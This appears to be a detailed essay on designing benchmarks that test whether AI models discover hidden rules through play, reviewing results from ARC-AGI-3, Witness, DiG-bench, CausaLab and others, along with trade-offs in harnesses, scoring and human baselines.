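The models may instead have learnt how this kind of game tends to work. All the games come from one studio and share a format. The first level teaches the basics, each key does something consistent, and later levels combine earlier ideas. A player who knows this has an overhypothesis in the sense of the blicket experiments, and can skip much of the exploration that a newcomer needs. A company could also train a model on automatically generated games, since a program can check whether a player has won. The Foundation believes something similar happened with the puzzles in its earlier tests, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI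 or anyone else did this for ARC-AGI-3.

Results from other tests give this possibility some support. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index of ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, the same as the model it replaced. If Astra had become much better at dealing with unfamiliar problems in general, we might expect a higher score. But the index wasn't designed to measure learning in new environments, and the unchanged score reflected both gains and losses. Astra made far fewer factual errors and did better on long pieces of office work, but got worse at scientific programming, among other things.

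The two explanations also overlap, since an overhypothesis about a family of games is itself an abstraction. It is unclear how wide that family is. One way to find out is to train models on such games and then test them elsewhere, as *Witness* does. The evidence so far supports the claim that the best models can discover rules in games of this type, but how well they would do in environments with a very different format is still unknown.

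The Foundation already has data that could help answer this question. For each level, it has estimated the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game. People need more on their first attempt because they have to explore. If Astra regularly came close to the minimum in games whose rules nobody could guess from the opening picture, it probably already knew something about the rules. If it first used moves to test how the game worked and then played almost perfectly, it would look more like it had discovered the rules during play.

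A more direct test would use altered copies of the hidden games. A designer could take a game the model had just finished, change its colours and shapes, and swap the functions of the keys. A second version would keep the original appearance but change a rule. A model that had learnt the structure should finish the first version in fewer actions than a newcomer, and should soon notice the changed rule in the second. The Foundation's rule against similar games keeps such pairs out of ARC-AGI-3, so somebody would have to build them separately.

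## How can a benchmark show which step failed?

Suppose a model has 30 tries in the first lever room and never turns on the light. It may have misread the screen and registered a lever movement that didn't happen. It may have read the screen correctly but failed to infer that the red lever unlocks the other two. It may have inferred this but still pushed the levers in the wrong order, or inferred it on the fourth try and lost track of it by the tenth. All of these failures get the same score. Success is ambiguous too, because a model that tries all six orders will turn on the light even if it has inferred no rule.

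The software around the model can also be at fault. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to play Pac-Man, then changed only the software that offered it routes and carried out its choices. The model cleared the maze in 40 of 64 games with the original software and in 62 with the new software. Nearly all of the gain came from a better check on whether a route was safe. That change alone raised the total to 59, while making the agent stick to its chosen route lowered it to 39. The result covers only one maze, but anyone who saw only the first score would probably have blamed the model.

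If an agent is made of separate parts, a tester can check each part's output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) does this for navigation agents by comparing reference versions with what the agent detected, remembered, planned and did. One problem is that it scores a plan by how closely the route follows an expert model's, so a good but unusual route would count as an error.

A language model that reads a board and answers with a move has no such parts to check. The examiner can instead supply one step ready-made and see how much the score improves. In the lever room, that might look like this:

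| What the examiner supplies | What a large improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| The state of the levers in words instead of pictures | The model was misreading the screen |
| A full record of its earlier tries | It was forgetting them |
| The results of someone else's well-chosen tries | It was choosing poor tests |
| The rule | It couldn't find the rule, for one of the reasons above or because it drew the wrong conclusion |

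If the model still fails when it has the rule, the problem is more likely to be planning or carrying out the plan.

### Giving the system the rule

In Turn On Lights, the strongest models succeeded almost every time once they knew the rules. *DiG-bench* repeated this test with 70 games made of short lines of text, whose hidden rules include "Lilies grow only on the graves of roses". Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games without the rules and 69 with them. The rules it was given described how the game worked and how to win, but included no strategies. With them, the model also almost stopped using the sandbox that many of the games provide for experiments. This shows that it could plan well enough to win nearly all of the games, and that its main difficulty was finding the rules.

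*DiG-bench* also tested for misreading by translating five ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people, although it had scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 itself. This suggests that the visual format caused much of the difficulty, but the translation may also have solved part of the puzzle, because whoever writes the text version has to decide which cells form an object. The *DiG-bench* harness also let models keep their earlier reasoning, which we know makes a big difference.

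### The Witness puzzles

*Witness*, from September 2026, applies several of these checks to the same kind of puzzle. The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal and then submits it. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid. A rule might require the path to separate squares of different colours. The game rejects a path that breaks a rule and highlights the cells where the error occurred.

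In the main test, 18 models each played 17 private games five times, with 20 levels per game. The standard harness described the board in text and kept notes for the model, but didn't let it run code. Claude Fable 5 did best, solving 414 of 1,700 possible levels, or 24%.

The 24% figure makes the model look weaker than it was, because a run ends at the first level the model can't solve, and all later levels count as unsolved. Fable 5 finished two of its 85 runs, so it must have failed one level in each of the other 83. It therefore solved 414 of the 497 levels it reached, or 83%. The 24% mostly reflects how far the model got before its first failure, while the 83% overstates its overall ability because the first levels are easy ones that teach the rules.

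The main score covers only the first five levels and rewards action efficiency much as ARC-AGI-3 does. Fable 5 led with 36.4 out of 100, ahead of GPT-6 Astra Pro with 29.8. But Astra Pro finished all 20 levels in ten of its runs, compared with two of Fable's, so Astra Pro was better at the long games.

The researchers then changed the harness for four of the models:

| Set-up | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
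|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the board in text | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| The same, with the raw grid instead | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Minimal harness with the raw grid | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prime Agent, which can run code | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |

The first two rows differ only in how the board appears. Opus 5 did equally well with both, while Kimi K3 lost about two thirds of its score with the raw grid. Testing only the raw grid might have suggested that Kimi was much worse than Opus 5 at finding rules, when much of the difference was in reading the board. The minimal harness also removed the notes and other support, so its scores can't show which of these changes mattered.

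Prime Agent more than doubled Opus 5's score, but the model didn't always work out the rule before winning a level. A script can list possible paths across a small grid and submit them until the game accepts one. The researchers rescored the same runs, removing any level that a script had won while the model wasn't monitoring it or after three or more failed submissions in one go. They also removed every later level in the run, since the model might have used what it had learnt by then. Opus 5's score fell to 55.3. When they counted only levels where the model had typed the winning moves itself, without getting them from code, the score fell to 4.4.

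I put more weight on 55.3 than on 4.4. The stricter score excludes a level even if the model worked out the rule and then wrote a program to find a path that obeyed it, which seems a sensible way to play. The researchers say these scores don't estimate how the models would do without code.

On the two hardest tiers of *DiG-bench*, Opus 5 did no better with Prime Agent than with the basic harness, possibly because a program that generates candidate answers and tries them all is less useful in those games. If so, a large gain from code in one game and none in another would reflect differences between the games more than the model's abilities.

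### When knowing the rule doesn't help

*Witness* also gave some models a written statement of each game's rules. Anything extra in the prompt might help a model, so the paper compared this statement with a text of the same length that gave general advice on how to test ideas but no rules. Both texts explained what each key did. This experiment used eight public games, with the models' separate reasoning mode switched off, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

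| Model | No extra text | General advice | The rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after some training on other games | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |

When given the rules, Opus 5 solved all five levels in every run. The people who set the standard for efficiency had to discover the rules as they played, so a model could in principle score close to 100 without being told them. Opus 5 scored 34 points higher with the rules than with advice, which is therefore good evidence that finding the rules was its main difficulty.

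Qwen3.8-27B gained only one point more from the rules than from the advice. It could hardly use the rules even when it was given them, so this small gap is almost no evidence of whether it could have found them itself. After training, the same model could use the rules well, and the gap grew to 27 points. A model may need to get better at one step before a test can show that it is bad at another.

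A model that is told the rule, for example that red unlocks the other two levers, doesn't have to infer it, choose good tests or remember the results. To separate inference from the other two steps, an examiner would have to supply the evidence but not the rule. GX-Chen and colleagues did this with blickets, and the models they tested still made mistakes.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

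An examiner can also ask the model to state the rule, as Beger and colleagues did with ConceptARC. Models working from pictures sometimes stated the intended rule but gave the wrong answer, partly because they got the size of the grid wrong. The models often used code to analyse the picture when they could run it, and o3's share of correct grids rose from 5.6% to 29.2% with code available.

Judging written rules takes people a lot of time. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model state its theory in a fixed format that a program can check. In an imaginary laboratory, crystals have properties such as temperature, radiation, conductivity and frequency, and hidden equations determine how these properties affect each other. The model is given some earlier measurements, changes the properties of one crystal to see what happens, and then predicts the frequency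 of a second crystal that obeys the same equations. At each step, it also writes down its hypothesis about which properties affect which, and its equation for the frequency.

Predictions are either right or wrong. The causal diagram gets a score from 0 to 1, which combines how many of the model's arrows are real with how many of the real arrows it found. With six variables, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort did as follows:

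| What the model could do | Correct predictions | Score for the causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only read measurements | 92% | 0.47 |
| Read measurements and intervene | 80% | 0.80 |

The model that could only read made better predictions but was much worse at working out how the system worked. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct predictions often don't reflect correct discovery of the mechanism. That is true, but this task makes it easy to predict correctly without discovering the whole mechanism, because the second crystal's other properties are all visible and the model needs only the equation for the frequency. Suppose that the frequency is always 10 plus three times the conductivity, and that temperature affects conductivity. A model that wrongly has conductivity affecting temperature will still predict every frequency correctly, and will be wrong only about the effect of changing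 the temperature. High accuracy therefore needn't come from luck or a shortcut, since the model may have learnt the part of the mechanism that it needed.

The two scores also diverged in the other direction when the researchers replaced straight-line equations with quadratic ones. In systems of four variables, GPT-5-mini's accuracy halved from 48% to 24%, but its diagrams were no worse. It still identified which variables affected which, but had the wrong formula. A single score for "understanding the system" would not have shown which step failed.

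The written theories also help show where a failed run went wrong. If the final theory fits all the data the model collected but is still false, the model needed more or better tests. If the theory contradicts the data, the model drew the wrong conclusion or forgot something. Most failed runs ended with a theory that contradicted the data and about half of the allowed interventions unused. Asking the model to check its theory against the data before answering raised accuracy from 48% to 60%. This check is probably worth adding, but the gain is six more correct answers on 50 systems, which could easily be chance.

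In another experiment, GPT-5-mini received the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of choosing its own. Its prediction accuracy on four variables rose from 48% to 90%, but its causal diagrams got worse. The model's own interventions were therefore better for working out the causal diagram, which the researchers would have missed if they had looked only at accuracy.

### Exploring first and testing later

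In most games, a model explores and tries to win at the same time. It may stop exploring as soon as it finds something that works, and then we can't tell how much it has learned about the rest of the environment. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of strategy games. The player first explores a world without a goal or score, for as long as it chooses, and can reset the world at any time. It is told what kind of test will follow but not the details.

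The test then takes one of three forms:

- The player sees a recording with parts hidden and chooses what belongs in the hidden part of the last picture.
- One of the rules changes during play, and the player has to say when.
- The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

Memorising one successful sequence of moves would help a player little in the first two tests. In the lever room, knowing only that red then blue turns on the light wouldn't help someone notice that green had stopped working. The format also lets researchers compare people with models without asking either to write down a rule.

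People beat all five models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all three kinds of test. But for each problem, Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores as the human score, to allow for participants who weren't trying. On a test marked right or wrong, this counts a problem as solved even if only five of the 20 people solved it. Each model had one attempt. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap. The models are also now more than a year old.

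The records of exploration are more useful. People reset the world more often than the models did on average in 33 of the 43 worlds, while Claude Sonnet 4 never reset in 31 of them. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would in a controlled experiment that changes one thing at a time. The researchers say they haven't shown that resets caused the better scores. They could find out by requiring some models to reset and replay, or by giving a model a person's record of exploration and seeing whether it then passed the test.

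During the test, some models detected that their observations contradicted a rule they had learnt, but still used that rule to make their prediction. Better exploration might not have solved this problem. A benchmark that ended with the exploration phase would not have revealed it, because the rule had worked until then.

### Testing new rules at two distances

A model that gets better at puzzles with hidden rules after training may have learnt those particular rules or something more general. *Witness* tested this by training Qwen3.8-27B on 22 games and holding out eight others. Four of these combined rules from the training games in new ways, and four used basic rules absent from the training games. A model that had only memorised the training rules and could combine them should improve on the first four but not the other four.

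The model earned one point for each level it solved, with a small penalty for each extra call to make a decision and no reward for describing the rule correctly. It improved on both kinds of game. On games with new basic rules, it started near zero and ended up doing about as well as on the new combinations. The researchers also used these eight games to choose which version of the trained model to keep, which can make the improvement look larger than it is. The 17 private games are a better test. On those, the score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and the number of levels solved rose from 67 to 122, which is still less than one and a half per run.

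That gain is real, but it may not come from better rule discovery. In the rule-card experiment, ten rounds of training raised the model's score by about 8 points when it didn't know the rules and by about 38 when it did. So the biggest change was in how well it could use a rule. Better planning alone could also have helped it in the private games, since a model that has found a rule must still draw a path that obeys it. Training a second copy on the same games with the rules in the prompt could separate the effects of planning and discovery. If that copy improved just as much on the private games, the first model's gain didn't come from practice at discovering rules.

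The tests outside the puzzles give better evidence of a change in discovery, because none of them involves drawing paths:

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank: decoding invented ciphers | 73.8% | 78.6% | 4.8 |
| PhysGym: finding physical laws by experiment | 44.7% | 48.1% | 3.4 |
| WILT: share of wrong rules eliminated in five experiments | 86.3% | 88.6% | 2.3 |
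| Failing-to-Falsify: choosing tests that could prove its theory wrong | 50.7% | 55.4% | 6.1 |

The last gain is calculated from a matched subset of the results, so it differs from the difference between the two percentages. The average gain was 4.1 points, with a plausible range of 2.1 to 6.2. Only the gains on CipherBank and WILT were clearly more than chance. The WILT gain is the smallest but the most relevant, because WILT measures whether the model chose informative experiments. These gains suggest that practice with hidden rules helps modestly with quite different tasks. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters didn't improve even on the training games.

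### Looking inside the model

All of these methods infer what a model is doing from its behaviour. With open models, researchers can also read and alter the internal activity. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) did this with questions about everyday events. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, but people and models often missed it. Surface details also mattered a lot to people. With coffee on the table, 79% of participants answered correctly, but with stew, fewer than 1% did.

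The researchers wanted to know whether models responded to the structure of a question or its content. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They gave the model a sentence such as "The painting is North of Ali", but replaced the output of one head with what it would have produced for a different sentence. The other sentence differed either in structure, with South in place of North, or only in content, with a mountain in place of the painting. They classed the head as sensitive to abstraction if the structural change affected the answer more, and as sensitive to content if the content change did.

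They found both content heads and abstraction heads. They then switched off the most sensitive heads of each kind and compared the resulting answers with people's. Switching off the content heads soon made the answers much less like people's. Switching off the abstraction heads made less difference than switching off heads at random. So the models represented structure, but how closely their answers resembled people's depended mainly on content.

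This is good evidence about what makes these models answer like people, including when people are wrong, but weaker evidence about what lets a model reason correctly. The main analysis used a 12-billion-parameter model that got only 61% of the questions right, and Studdiford and Lupyan say they can't draw strong conclusions about the best models, which they couldn't inspect. How they chose the heads may also matter. They ranked each head by the difference between its two kinds of sensitivity, so a head essential for both would be on neither list. They drew the random heads from the rest, which may be why removing them did more damage than removing the abstraction heads.

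Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied a case where a model's internal activity and its answer disagree. They used 80 questions that contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. The probe was right at least 97% of the time on each of eight open models, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

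A probe can show that the models contain information about the answer, but not that they knew the answer and couldn't say it. Similarly, a notebook with the results of all six tries in the lever room contains the working orders, and a program could learn to read them off even if the notebook's owner never looked at it. To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

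Ding and Zhang tried this in three ways on a model with 7 billion parameters:

1. They erased the pattern that separated one answer from the other. This removed 96% of the difference between the model's response to a question and its response to the same question with cause and effect swapped. Erasing a random pattern did almost nothing, so the model was using the pattern for something.
2. They made the pattern stronger or weaker without changing anything else. The yes-or-no answers hardly changed.
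3. They copied in the whole internal state, at one layer, from a matching question that agreed with common sense. This corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers.

The third result shows that the state at that layer can control the answer, but not that the model's own state contained the right answer in a form it could use. The copied state came from another question and may have brought that question's answer with it. The number of corrections is also less impressive than it looks, since guessing between the two possible answers would have corrected about half of the 42 wrong ones. Copying in a random state corrected far fewer, so the choice of state did matter.

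The probe is also less reliable than its 97% accuracy suggests. When the researchers trained it on one wording and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to 67% on average, so it had partly learnt how the questions were phrased.

The same 7-billion-parameter model got 26% of the questions right when it had to say yes or no, and 99% when it had to choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one the other way round. This is the paper's most practical finding, because a benchmark designer can make the comparison with any model, including one that only its developer can inspect.

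Neither study involved a model exploring an environment. In the lever room, researchers could find the activity in the model that differs between common-cause and common-effect rooms, whatever the levers are called. They could then let the model find its first solution in a common-cause room and replace that activity with its common-effect version. If the model was using the structure, it should now keep the second lever and change the first, rather than the reverse. If it carries on as before, it probably wasn't using the representation, even though researchers could read it.

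## What must the designer of such a test trade away?

A benchmark needs tightly controlled puzzles to show which step failed, but that control usually makes the puzzles less like the problems people care about. Designers face several such trade-offs, and their choices affect what a good score is evidence for.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. Of the benchmark papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

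### One small puzzle or many games?

Two of Bean and colleagues' recommendations conflict here. They ask designers to control for unrelated skills that could affect the score, which favours a small puzzle like the lever room. They also ask for tasks that represent the whole range of the ability, which favours variety. In a lever room, we can calculate what each hypothesis predicts and change one thing at a time, but a good result may apply only to lever rooms. *DiG-bench* is much more varied. In one of its games, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them, but nobody can calculate how many moves understanding that rule should save in another game.

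*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks on whether different tests measure a common ability. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The game benchmarks don't converge well. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even with the less helpful harness, about twice Claude Opus 5's score. On *Witness*, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Astra (30.6 against 27.6), despite a smaller reasoning allowance. The benchmarks also differ in how they show the board and what they let a model remember, so the disagreement doesn't prove that they measure different abilities, but it is a good reason not to treat either score as a measure of abstraction in general.

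Small puzzles also have fewer parts that can break. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 coding-agent tasks that had been extensively reviewed before release. They found defects in 28. One task rejected any solution that changed even one byte of a database file, though its instructions didn't forbid this. In 43% of the faulty tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed after release, such as a software package or a website. A lever room can't break this way because it doesn't depend on anything outside itself. Repairing the tasks raised some scores by more than 10 points but left the ranking of agents much the same.

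Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI auditor to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported major defects in 13% of mathematics tasks and 21% of tasks for agents. Faults in the software environment were almost absent from question-and-answer tests and more common where the software was complicated. These rates are rough because the auditor reports some defects wrongly and misses others. In separate checks, 8 of its 11 findings on tasks that people reviewed by hand were fully correct, and it missed a third of the defects that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed.

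### Generated or hand-made?

A designer who wants many puzzles can generate them automatically. *Witness* describes the most detailed procedure for hidden-rule games. It starts with a rule in ordinary language and goes through these steps:

1. It writes a specification and generates two separate programs from it. It then compares their verdicts on every possible path across a set of test boards. After up to four rounds of corrections, it rejects the rule if the programs still disagree.
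2. It removes the rule and checks that more paths become valid. If none do, the rule wasn't excluding anything.
3. It rejects rules that duplicate existing ones or merely limit the length of the path.
4. It generates a large pool of levels and rejects any that a simple greedy strategy can solve, or that random play solves more than four times in 1,000.
5. It selects levels so that each wrong rule on a prepared list fails on at least one of them.
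6. A language model kept out of the earlier steps plays the finished game without being told the rule. Independently written checks then repeat the filters, and a replay confirms that every stored solution works.

This procedure rejected 5 of 42 candidate rules and 97% of candidate levels. It kept 760 levels, so it must have generated around 25,000.

The first step should catch most programming errors, but not a mistake in the specification, because both programs follow it. The fifth step deals directly with simpler rules that also fit, at least for the wrong rules on the list. The limit on random play is less strict than it sounds. If it applies to each submitted path, a solver that used its 300 actions to submit about 50 random paths would beat a level that just met the limit 18% of the time.

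A more serious problem is that the pipeline rejected rules mostly because models couldn't learn them. Some of those rules were probably unfair, but the filter could also remove rules that people can discover and models can't, which belong in a benchmark that compares the two. This risk is hard to assess because the paper's main text describes the blind player as a language model, while its appendix describes human judges.

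The ARC Prize Foundation used people to filter its 414 hand-made candidate games, and kept 135. This approach takes much longer, and the foundation's developers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it. But the resulting games are more varied than the *Witness* games, which all involve drawing a path across a grid.

A generator can put the same rule on new boards, or a different rule on boards that look the same, as often as an experiment needs. For testing transfer, this ability may matter more than variety. *Witness* used it to check its training results and found that, in four of the training games, the trained model's gains carried over to boards it had never practised on.

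### Public or secret?

If a test is public, other researchers can inspect it, but developers can also train on it. The Foundation now hides a larger share of its tests. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. *Schema* (2026) points out that the hidden games aren't available for general academic use, so outside researchers have to rely on the easier public ones.

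*DiG-bench*, by contrast, published 21 of its 70 games, three from each of seven levels of difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about the same share of public and private games, so an outsider can learn something about the private games from the public ones. But the more alike the two sets are, the more a developer can gain by training on the public games.

Secrecy also makes defects harder to find. Within months of Terminal-Bench 2.0's release, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks, and Buchanan and colleagues used these reports in their audit. Nobody outside the Foundation can report faults in its hidden games. A reasonable compromise is to keep the current set secret and publish it once a new set replaces it. A generator makes new sets much easier to produce, and the one in *Witness* was designed so that sets could be replaced regularly.

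### One harness for everyone?

ARC Prize now publishes scores from both kinds of harness, which is a fair way to settle the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. But even a shared harness isn't neutral. The harness in *Witness* includes instructions to prefer the simplest explanation and never to record a rule after a single observation. The second instruction is bad advice in a puzzle that always behaves the same way, because one result can be enough to settle a question.

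That harness also makes a random move whenever a model's reply contains no plan, and counts the move against the model. This affected the score of 47.7 that Qwen3.8-27B got, after some training, with the rules in its prompt, because 57% of its replies contained no plan. The model tended to think about the rules until it reached the limit on reply length, so its score partly reflects that limit.

Limits on time and money can have the same effect. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired Terminal-Bench ran out of time. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the limit, a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared, so the gap had mostly reflected speed. *DiG-bench* stopped most commercial models' runs once they had cost $200, or $100 for GPT-5.5, and counted a stopped run as a loss.

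How well a harness works may also depend on the model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that the ranking of coding agents reversed when they used a different model. It recommends that an evaluation name both the harness and the model it tested, which seems like the minimum a designer should do.

### Counting successes or counting actions?

Counting successes is simple, but it can't distinguish among systems that always fail or among those that always succeed. Twelve of the 18 models in the main *Witness* test never finished a game, so a count of finished games would have ranked those twelve equal. Counting actions can separate systems that all succeed, but it discourages experiments that don't lead directly to the goal. For that reason, *DiG-bench* ignores the number of steps as long as the player stays within the limit.

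A count of actions can also hide failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 18 of the 70 games, but on the levels that both it and people beat, it used about as few steps as people did (46 on average, against 49). One solution is to graph the share of puzzles solved within each number of actions, which shows efficiency and still counts the failures.

The details of an efficiency score can decide which system comes first. *Witness* published three versions for the same runs on the first five levels:

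| How the score treats actions | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people, with a cap on each level | 36.4 | 30.6 | 29.8 |
| Compared with people, with no cap | 156.3 | 210.9 | 224.1 |
| Compared with the shortest solution | 20.9 | 21.2 | 19.5 |

Without a cap, a model that finishes a level in a quarter of the actions a human needs gets 16 times the normal credit for it, so a few very fast levels can outweigh many failures. The cap prevents this but hides how far a model surpasses people. In the last row, the three models are nearly equal.

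The forum commenter momom2 objected that ARC-AGI-3's score is most informative close to human performance, because it squares the ratio of actions and gives more weight to later levels. The launch scores support this, since they were all below 1% and gave little information about how the models differed.

The Foundation also changed its scoring after a preview. It had compared systems with the second-best person on each level, but then found a level where an unlucky early choice put the best result out of reach. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, using the median person instead and raising the cap from 100% to 115% increased scores by only about half a point.

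### How much should a failed try reveal?

Because OpenLock shows whether each lever moved, knowing the structure of a four-lever room saves a perfect reasoner only an eighth of an attempt on average. If the player could see only whether the door unlocked, each failed attempt would rule out its first lever as a common cause and its second as a common effect. The first success would therefore take 2.5 attempts on average, whether or not the player knew the structure. After that, a player who didn't know the structure would waste one attempt half the time. Finding all three solutions would take that player 5 attempts on average, compared with 4.5 for a player who knew the structure.

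Hiding the movement of the levers therefore makes the structure four times as valuable, but adds about one attempt per room. Real players would probably need more extra attempts than that, because they would have less to help them recover from a mistake. If the feedback is too sparse, weaker systems never succeed and learn nothing that could transfer. The feedback in Turn On Lights is nearly that sparse, since the game gives no reason for a failed move. *Witness* highlights the cells where a path broke a rule, which helps players learn but also gives them part of the diagnosis.

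### Who counts as human?

"Human performance" means very different things in these benchmarks. The table includes AI GameStore, a collection of games adapted from ones made for people. *VISTA* (2026) describes the AI GameStore human study.

| Benchmark | Who played | Conditions | What models are compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Paid members of the public | One attempt of up to 30 minutes | Median number of actions among those who finished the level |
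| *DiG-bench* | People from academic and puzzle-solving circles | First attempts, with advice to take their time and use pen and paper | Whether anyone won |
| *Witness* | Members of the team who hadn't seen the rules | Failed tries and resets within a successful play counted | Average number of actions in successful plays |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Two minutes per game | Median score |

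Three of the four leave out people who failed. In ARC Prize's figures for its public games, only 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with the whole game finished. In one game, only 2 of 14 people finished, so the human standard for its last level comes from two people. The Foundation also excluded participants who rushed through games without trying, which is sensible but makes the remaining group look better.

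None of this contradicts the Foundation's claim that people can solve every game, but that is easy to mistake for a claim about what most people can do. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites results from an earlier set of ARC puzzles, where each task went to ten online workers. At least one worker succeeded on 99% of the tasks, but the average worker solved only 64%.

Practice matters as much as recruitment. During the preview of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize couldn't tell whether people playing on its website were seeing a game for the first time, so it set up a controlled study. A test of transfer also needs to give people and models the same practice rooms and the same access to their old notes, but the lever experiment with language models did neither.

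Designers often don't report such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of the 49 with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, would be a good starting point. It covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Reports on hidden-rule puzzles should also state how much practice participants had and how the scores of those who gave up were handled.

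### Many cheap runs or a few expensive ones?

The same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts at programming tasks in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the configurations tested finished a task on some runs but not on others.

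A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed to detect a real difference four times out of five:

*runs per system ≈ 16 × (spread between runs ÷ difference to detect)²*

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that, with a typical spread of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Repeated runs are affordable for lever rooms but hard to afford for long games. A single pass through *DiG-bench* at the $200 limit could cost up to $14,000 per model, which helps explain why it ran most models only once per game.

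The designer also has to choose between repeating a few games and playing more games once. Suppose a model's score varies by 30 points from game to game and by 15 points between runs of the same game. Playing 17 games five times each leaves an uncertainty of about 7.5 points in the average. Playing 85 games once each takes the same number of runs but cuts the uncertainty to about 3.6 points, because repeating the 17 games can't show whether they were unusually easy for the model. The error margins in *Witness* come from repeats of the same 17 games, so they understate how much its scores might change with a new set of games.

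Repeats are more useful for a narrower question, such as whether practice helps in one kind of room.

### A worked design

The following design is an illustration, which nobody has run. Its numbers assume a solver that always chooses the most informative test.

A room has one light and six levers of different colours, which stay down when pushed and can be lifted again. Exactly two levers affect the light. In a "both" room, the light is on when both are down, and in an "either" room, it is on when at least one is. Subjects know this, but not which two levers affect the light or which kind of room they are in. The 15 possible pairs and two kinds of room give 30 possible rules. Subjects test levers until they are ready to name the rule.

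The best first test depends on what the solver expects. A solver that doesn't know which kind of room it is in should put down three levers, because that turns on the light under exactly half of the rules. If it expects a "both" room, it should put down four, which gives the light a 40% chance of coming on, and if it expects an "either" room, it should put down two. The first test can therefore reveal what the solver expects from earlier rooms before the new room has given any feedback, which isn't possible in OpenLock. Knowing that the room is a "both" room also cuts the average number of tests from 4.9 to 4.0.

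Each subject gets one of the seven kinds of preparation in the table, then finishes in a "both" room. In all the practice rooms, the red and blue levers matter. The final room either keeps this colour cue or shuffles it so that two other levers matter. The unrelated practice uses the same controls but has no hidden rule, such as copying a pattern of levers.

| Preparation | If practice teaches the structure | If practice teaches only colours | If practice teaches only general skills |
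|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 levers first; 4.9 tests | 3 levers first; 4.9 tests | 3 levers first; slowest |
| Unrelated practice | Same as none | Same as none | 3 levers first; faster than none |
| "Both" rooms, colours kept | 4 levers first; 4.0 tests | Red or blue alone; right after 1 test | Same as unrelated practice |
| "Both" rooms, colours shuffled | 4 levers first; 4.0 tests | Red or blue alone; wrong answer or a fresh start | Same as unrelated practice |
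| "Either" rooms, colours shuffled | 2 levers first; more tests or more errors | Red or blue alone; wrong answer or a fresh start | Same as unrelated practice |
| Reads another subject's record of "both" rooms, colours shuffled | 4 levers first; 4.0 tests | Red or blue alone; wrong answer or a fresh start | Little or no gain |
| Told that the light needs both | 4 levers first; 4.0 tests | 4 levers first; 4.0 tests | 4 levers first; 4.0 tests |

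A solver that has learnt only the colours tests only how the red and blue levers combine. It pushes red alone and infers that it is in an "either" room if the light comes on and a "both" room if not. When the colours have changed, the light stays off and the solver quickly but wrongly names red and blue. A more careful solver would push blue as well, see that the light was still off and start again.

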